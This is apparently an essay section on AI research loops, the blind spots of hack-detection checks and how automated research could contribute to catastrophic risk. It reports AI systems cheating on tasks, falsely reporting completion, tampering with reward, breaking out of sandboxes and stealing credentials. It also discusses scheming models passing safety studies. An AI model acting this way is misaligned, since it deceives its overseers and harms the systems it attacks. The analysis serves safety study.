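Two defences that each miss 30% of hacks would together miss only 9% if their failures were independent. If they fail on the same hacks, they still miss 30%. Judging by how each check works, the overlap depends on the kind of hack:

| Hack | Private score | New data of the same kind | Model reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers to the visible tests | Catches it | Catches it | Usually catches it |
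| A timer that always returns zero | Misses it if the private score uses the same timer | Misses it for the same reason | Usually catches it |
| Choosing the most common answer in a mathematics dataset | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless the model knows that the method should learn from a weak teacher |
| A program that suits a few test cases by luck | Usually catches it | Usually catches it | Misses it |

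Checks based on scores tend to miss the same hacks. A shortcut that works on every available dataset will pass checks that use a private score, a second test set or repeated runs, so adding more of these checks gives false confidence. Reading the transcript can catch some of these hacks, but it doesn't help with unintentional overfitting, which a score on new data usually exposes.

Instructions, self-critique and judge models also share a weakness, because they all rely on a language model to identify hacks. If an agent mistakenly treats the test data as allowed, a copy of the same model may make the same mistake and approve its transcript. AIDE²'s safeguards, an instruction and a private score, fail in different ways, but a shortcut that looks legitimate and raises the private score too would get past both.

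The hacker-fixer loop has a similar blind spot. Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker from the same generation as the agent under test will think of much the same attacks, which helps in defending against that agent. But the repairs on Terminal Bench reduced the success rate by 57% for attacks that a model had invented and by only 22% for attacks that human researchers had suggested. People still found loopholes that the models had missed, so a human attacker may add more protection than a second model of the same kind.

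## How these loops could contribute to catastrophic risk

An agent that fakes a faster kernel wastes some money, but the harm could be greater if developers use similar loops to build, train and check much more capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilization of global systems. Experiment loops could contribute to such harm in three ways, which the table breaks into steps.

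| Route | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Research outruns checking | AI speeds up AI research | Observed |
| Research outruns checking | Human review becomes a bottleneck | Observed for code at Anthropic |
| Research outruns checking | People miss a dangerous flaw because newer models arrive too fast | Conjecture |
| Gamed results win trust | Agents produce results that look better than they are | Observed |
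| Gamed results win trust | Some of these results get past reviewers | Observed on benchmarks |
| Gamed results win trust | A developer relies on them and releases a dangerous model | Conjecture |
| Score-seeking spreads | A model learns in training to cheat for reward | Observed |
| Score-seeking spreads | It does harm outside its task | Observed, mostly in simulations |
| Score-seeking spreads | It does so with enough access to cause a catastrophe | Conjecture |

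### Faster research, slower checks

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the early steps of the first route, using internal company figures. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Human review of all this code has become a bottleneck. If engineers spend as many hours on review as in 2024, each line gets an eighth of the attention.

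Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change too. In a test on old code, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that led to past incidents on claude.ai. The extra check is useful, but it would still have missed about two thirds of those bugs.

The same essay shows how uneven the speed-up is. In one test, Claude must make a small training script run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

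Models' judgment has improved more slowly. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A judge model preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time. Anthropic selected both sets by how well the researcher had done, so the results don't measure whose judgment is better in typical cases.

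Faster research becomes dangerous if safety checks take as long as before. For example, Anthropic's policy describes a normal year in which more compute and better algorithms together amount to a ninefold scale-up. At double the pace, the scale-up would be 81-fold. If a thorough safety assessment takes three months, the newest models advance by a factor of 1.7 during the assessment at the normal pace and by a factor of 3 at the doubled pace, so the findings describe a model that is further behind the newest one. People wouldn't necessarily miss something dangerous, because AI can also speed up some of the checks and a developer can choose to wait for the results.

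### The thresholds in force

Under its current policy, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier pace, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

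In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but added that it was becoming harder to rule out that it had. In its original review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

By November, Anthropic had changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this uncertain. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because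 benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. But the company hasn't published its forecast, so outsiders can't check it.

They can't check much of the other evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unpublished company data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate's uncertainty range is about 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide to establish whether the pace has doubled.

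In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. There is still little direct evidence that gains compound.

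At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, and AI systems that search those logs for dangerous behaviour by employees or models. It also plans systematic tests of its models' alignment and risk reports with outside review. These measures would make problems easier to notice, but they don't limit how fast the company works. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, such as that a developer should make a strong case that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

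OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to deploy it. The safeguards during development matter for self-improvement because a model can speed up research inside a company without being released. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

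### Safety research that is hard to check

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that a plan to have each generation of AI agents help show that the next is safe could fail catastrophically, even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Under this plan, the research ends in an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys that model and uses it to help assess the one after it.

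The risk comes from tasks that have no clear measure of success and that people judge badly. For instance, researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they test weaker models or invent artificial scenarios. They then have to decide how well the results apply to the real case.

They also have to combine many studies whose errors may be related. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and agents run ten studies to find out. A safe model passes every study, and a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. Let *L* be the chance that a scheming model passes all ten. If the new model passes them all, the probability that it is scheming is:

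P = 0.2L / (0.2L + 0.8)

If the studies are independent, *L* is 1 in 1,024 and *P* is about 0.02%. If there is instead a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption, which would let a scheming model pass every one, *L* rises to about 10% and *P* to about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times as high. Adding more studies that rest on the same assumption could never bring *P* below 2.4%.

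Bowkis and colleagues expect agents with the same weights and training data to share false assumptions more than human researchers do. Training on human approval also tends to leave in place the mistakes that reviewers overlook. Some may be mistakes no person would think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later experiments correct such errors in most fields, but in AI safety research they may come to light only after the developer has deployed a dangerous model.

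Agents already give misleading reports on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing a task. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and no developer is known to have deployed a dangerous model because of a gamed safety result.

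*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) replies that some safety research is comparatively safe to automate. In its experiments on ten alignment failures, benchmarks chosen in advance measured whether a fix worked, so an agent could not succeed just by persuading a person. In a further test, 12 agents worked for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together.

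This is a good answer for failures that researchers already know how to measure. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept that a new or rare failure may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents nothing to optimize. Other failures may appear only when a model works for days, so each experiment takes much longer. They also note that their agents made little effort to avoid detection, but that a more reward-seeking agent might manipulate the evaluations. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both treat measurable work as the easier part. Neither shows how much of the most important safety research is measurable.

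Self-improvement loops may cause safety work to fall behind capability research. The survey by Chen and colleagues ranks the signals that guide self-improvement by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and finds that the strongest demonstrated gains follow this ranking. Developers can usually measure capabilities more reliably than safety, so the loops would speed up capability research more.

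Claude Sonnet 5's work on training data for the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 is the closest existing example of the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe. A gamed result could enter a later model's training if, for example, an agent optimizes against the same audit that gives the final score. But the winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples, few enough for people to read them all.

### From chasing scores to doing harm

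In 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to seek reward by cheating. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reports that its researchers trained an Opus-class model with large-scale reinforcement learning on many of the company's real training tasks that were vulnerable to reward hacks. They consider the resulting model, "Hacker-Opus", a plausible stand-in for what an ordinary training run might produce without a serious effort to prevent and detect hacking.

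In simulated tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials, and attacked internal and external systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It also complied when a researcher asked for help with weapons and a cyberattack.

When the model stole an answer key, it may have been applying a familiar strategy for raising its score in a setting where more harmful methods were available. That would not explain why it helped with weapons, which does not raise a score. Learning to cheat may have changed the model's behaviour more broadly, or long training on tasks that never rewarded a refusal may have made it refuse less often.

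Score-seeking has also done harm outside simulations. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a benchmark.

A catastrophe would probably require a model with much more access and influence. Anthropic's policy describes an AI company that relies heavily on models that could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence used to assess their safety. The idea that a score-seeking model would use that access to gain lasting power is conjecture. A model that pursues only its score on the current task has little reason to plan beyond that task.

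Loops like AIDE² change only the harness, so they can't train a model to seek reward. At worst they select a harness that encourages cheating, and a person can delete the lines that do so. The risk is greater in a system like SIA, which also trains the model, or when a developer trains a new model on records of agents' successful runs. If some of those runs succeeded by hacking, training on them teaches the model to hack.

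Anthropic also warns in its essay that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control. In the simplest version, misbehaviour starts in a share *f₀* of cases and changes by a factor *k* with each generation:

fₙ = f₀ · kⁿ

Starting from 1%, a *k* of 1.5 gives 58% after ten generations, while a *k* of 0.8 gives 0.1%. Nobody knows the value of *k*, which would depend on how well developers find and remove bad behaviour between generations. In the chains of coding agents that Hu and colleagues tested, at least one hack became more common from agent to agent, but those agents only read each other's code and did not train each other.

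### Reasons for doubt

A loop that rewrites only the harness should eventually run out of improvements if the model stays fixed, and most of AIDE²'s held-out gains came in the first half of its run. But AI companies also use better agents to help build their next model, and a new model gives the harness loop new room to improve. The expected slowdown is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a harness could improve itself without limit, but a much weaker reason to expect progress to stall when a company is improving the model too.

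Compute and experiment time also limit the loop. A month-long training run still takes a month, even if an agent thinks of it in a minute. Anthropic accepts that shortages of chips or energy could slow progress, and expects compute to set the pace in a fully automated laboratory. So far, however, METR has seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. TasteVal also found that models that choose experiments well get more out of the same machines. But this evidence comes from a period when progress was about twice as fast as before, and a limit that has no effect at that pace could still prevent a tenfold speedup.

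Reward hacking may slow research, because a company that keeps false gains, like the lookup table that replaced a real compiler in SpecBench, wastes compute building on them. But this effect is probably stronger in capability research than in safety research. A false gain in capability becomes obvious when the finished model performs no better, while a false gain in safety can stay hidden until the model meets a situation nobody tested.

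Some researchers think the companies are exaggerating. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who wrote that big AI companies were joining a "hype train". It also quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who expects progress to continue but sees no cause for concern. Sceptics have reason to distrust a company's estimates of its own progress. In Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's estimate is harder to dismiss because it comes from an outside organisation, although METR depended on Anthropic for its data.

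### Proposals

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster propose that developers aim to build AI that is good at doing research with people, from finding ideas to running experiments, rather than AI that improves itself. They argue that this would be faster and safer than leaving people out.

The evidence that human input helps research agents is mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that starting agents from human ideas made no difference when the benchmarks were already fixed, but in Meta's AutoBenchmark experiment, a few human instructions produced a much more demanding test. People may therefore help most by deciding what to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

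Competition discourages companies from keeping people involved. In the same study, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. A company that involves people at every step will pay more, and may move more slowly, than one that doesn't.

A coordinated slowdown would address this directly. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way everyone could verify. It argues that one company pausing alone would mostly change who is in front. Several companies in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who decides. Verification would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that continued in secret could take the lead.

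Anthropic has since begun to treat the speed of research as a separate policy question. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on the company's plan for a framework on the subject, and its chief executive has proposed principles for legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

A pause would give people more time to check research but would not make them better at it. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could help people improve. In one, non-experts judge difficult research with AI help, and experts who know the right answers grade their judgments. In another, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with help from other agents. Researchers could already run both experiments with current models to measure which errors reviewers miss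 and which review methods catch errors.
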